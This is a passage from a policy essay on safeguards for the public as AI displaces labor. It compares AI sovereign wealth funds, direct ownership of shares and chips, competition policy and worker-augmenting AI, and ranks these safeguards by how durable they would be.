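A government can also take a share of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and says it could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Alaska pays its residents about that much from oil.

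OpenAI has floated a much smaller version. It proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman wants every leading American AI lab to put 5 percent of its stock into a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that a year would give each American about $6. Even a 5 percent stake in every company Sanders has in mind would pay each person only about $100.

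| | Value of the public's stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |
| 5 percent of the same companies | $700 billion | About $100 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | About $6 |

These sums could grow a great deal if AI takes over most work, but they could also shrink. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if they lost value, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but it would own half the stock, so the fund would take half the loss and people who relied on the dividend would get less.

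Stock held in a fund has an advantage over a tax, because a legislature has to renew or defend a tax every year but would have to take a drastic step to give away a fund. Alaska and Venezuela showed, though, that a government can keep a fund and stop paying the dividend, or stop saving. In the worked example, the government would pay 10 instead of 40.

A stipend also doesn't give people a say in how AI companies are run. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders presents this as democratic control of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider US economy. Four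 commissioners could decide how to vote half the AI industry's stock, which would make them a powerful check on the companies but would also give great power to any president who managed to control them. China's government already has decision-making rights in many of the AI firms it invests in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), but those rights haven't given Chinese citizens any more say.

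Public ownership would also change the government's incentives. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would have a reason to help the company grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It would also have money at stake when deciding whether to delay a dangerous model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects AI companies of offering public stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

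In Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, people who live on wages vote to restrain automation. People who lived on AI dividends would have reason to favor it, so a fund that paid generous dividends might weaken support for other safeguards among the voters most likely to insist on them.

By the summer of 2026, the US government owned stakes in roughly 20 companies but did not share the proceeds with citizens, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups, but it is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay dividends.

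### Shares and chips in people's own hands

People could instead own the shares directly. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put AI stock into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a government fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

Individual ownership does better on the test. A government can cut a dividend by doing nothing, but to take someone's shares it has to pass a law or send an officer, and the owner can sue. Everyone can see a seizure, so it is the kind of clear violation that Weingast thinks people can unite against. Rich investors would own the same kind of shares, and their worry about being next could easily cost a government more than 30.

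Property rights still depend on a government to enforce them. In 2008 Argentina's government was short of money, and its congress voted to move about $30 billion of private pension savings into the state system. Millions of people held these savings in individual accounts. The government could easily distinguish them from other investors, and wealthy Argentines with money in Miami had little reason to protest on their behalf.

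Broad ownership may also not last. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and didn't know what the vouchers would be worth, so they sold them for cash, and a small number of investors ended up with much of Russian industry. A country could prevent this by forbidding people to sell their AI shares, but then someone who needed an operation couldn't sell them to pay for it.

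Owning shares in a company doesn't always give people power over it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta while owning less than a fifth of its stock, because his shares carry extra votes.

Owning computing power would give people an income and something they could use themselves. A household with its own chips could run an AI system that worked for the family and that no company could switch off. But chips go out of date within a few years, so a household that received them only once would soon own little of value. It would need a continuing right to new ones, which is another promise. It would also need electricity, so a government that could cut off the power could stop the chips from running without seizing them.

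### Competition policy

Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool because governments, desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals, might give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies could then buy up much of the energy and transport industries and become part of the security state. By then workers would have lost the power to strike, while a handful of companies could "launch the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to AI.

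Competition would help limit the power of any one AI company. If five companies sold equally good AI, no single company could bring a country to a halt by refusing to serve it. Rivals also have a commercial reason to report each other's abuses, so regulators wouldn't have to find every abuse themselves.

But competition wouldn't make people necessary again, and it would push each company to automate faster.

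Breaking up a company also leaves the same people owning the pieces. When the Supreme Court split up Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept a stake in each of the new companies. Their shares soared, and he became richer.

Public funds and competition policy can also conflict. A government that owned half of the leading AI companies would lose money whenever a newcomer undercut them. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warns that a government shareholder would tend to protect established firms.

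### AI that makes people more useful

Drago and Laine would rather preserve the dependence than find a substitute for it. In *The Intelligence Curse* they propose building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In the longer run they want each person to have AI that follows only that person's instructions, so that everyone has some control in the AI economy. They also want to protect the world from AI disasters, such as engineered diseases, because people often cite the risk of these disasters as a reason to put a few people in charge of AI. And they want institutions closer to ordinary people.

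While people remain useful, nobody has to enforce a promise to them. For example, if people can still use their bargaining power to get 50 units of value, the powerful gain nothing by breaking a promise to give them 40. Governments could change taxes to encourage AI that keeps people useful. Gates says the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", since an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but not on software.

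Drago and Laine's own account of the labor market is the best argument against the plan. They imagine a company that tries an AI system costing $10,000 a year in place of junior staff, and finds after a year that involving people slows the system down and makes its work worse. Any company that kept its staff anyway would lose to competitors that didn't. If they are right, AI that helps people would sell well only until AI that replaces people was better and cheaper.

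In 2005, two amateur chess players using three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. For some years afterwards, many people thought such teams would always be better than a machine alone. Chess programs then improved so much that human advice seldom helped.

Drago and Laine hope that people will keep an advantage for years in long-range planning, taste and local knowledge. People may, but a job that draws on those strengths could be one of only a few left.

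### How the safeguards compare

No one has measured how hard it would be for a government to break any of these safeguards, so ranking them takes judgment. The safeguards near the top of the table rely least on people's work.

| Rank | Safeguard | Who enforces it once labor has no leverage | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divided control of armed and administrative AI | Rival branches with their own machines | The branches collude, or fight |
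| 2 | Elections and courts | Whoever controls force, if they obey results and rulings | One person controls all the force |
| 3 | Shares and chips that people own | Courts, and other owners who fear being next | People sell, or the government singles them out |
| 4 | Public funds and dividends | Voters and courts | The government keeps the fund and cuts the payments |
| 5 | Competition policy | Regulators and rival companies | The rivals don't need people either |
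| 6 | Taxes on AI use | Voters and tax inspectors | Lawmakers repeal or suspend the tax |
| 7 | AI that makes people more productive | Nobody needs to, while it pays | AI works better alone |
| 8 | Strikes and labor law | Courts, for the laws only | Lawmakers change the rules |

The safeguards are ranked by how well they would last, so a token tax ranks low even though it might help more people in the next five years than anything above it. Safeguards 3 to 6 all depend on people obeying courts or voters, so a country that pays a generous dividend but puts all its armed machines under a single commander has prioritized the wrong safeguard.

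### What to do early

While people still have leverage, they should secure the safeguards that are hardest to win. Suppose people could impose a loss of 50 units on the powerful by withholding their labor, and that this fell by 4 units a year. If the powerful would rather lose 30 units than share control of armed AI, people would have to insist on sharing it within the first five years. But workers who still have good jobs and strong unions may see no reason to use their leverage against a danger that hasn't arrived. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labor market from AI as of July 2026, and by the time the evidence is clear, people may have lost much of their leverage.

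Ownership is another safeguard that should be sought early. Passing a law to take half of the largest AI companies' stock is close to impossible now. Opponents would probably challenge it as unconstitutional, and in June 2026 Democrats were a minority in both houses of Congress. But passing it is unlikely to get easier as the companies grow richer and sell shares to pension funds and millions of small investors, who would then lose money under such a law.

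Other measures, such as a dividend or a jobs program, can wait, because a government that still answers to its voters can set them up quickly. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, Congress took about two weeks to agree on payments of $1,200 to most American adults, and the first money arrived in April. Waiting also lets the government act with better information about who has lost work and how much money AI is making.

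There is a serious case for locking in very little now. People writing rules in 2026 don't know what AI will look like in 2040, and by then tokens may matter as little as telegraph words do today. Early rules also reflect who has influence when lawmakers write them, and AI companies currently have a lot. Altman has been discussing the design of a public fund with the officials who might regulate his company.

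Rules that are hard to change can also cause harm for a long time. In 1978 California's voters put strict limits on property taxes into the state constitution to protect homeowners from sudden increases. The limits have lasted, but a family that bought a house last year may pay many times as much tax as neighbors who have lived in a similar house since the 1980s. A constitutional rule on AI income could go wrong in a similar way, and the people it hurt might no longer have the leverage to change it.

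This objection applies more to some safeguards than others. The right tax rate for tokens depends on forecasts of jobs and prices that are sure to be wrong. But a ban on letting one person command all of a country's armed machines would be worth having even if AI never put anyone out of work. It makes sense to entrench rules about who controls force and who can vote, and to set amounts of money through ordinary laws.

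Lawmakers can pass a financial safeguard now that takes effect only when it is needed. Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in their tax once AI profits become very large. Casar's bill ties its rates to a measure of unemployment that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. That measure is better than the usual unemployment rate, which falls when people give up looking. But a trigger like this works only if the government reports the statistics honestly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure, and in August 2025 President Trump fired its head hours after it released a weak jobs report.
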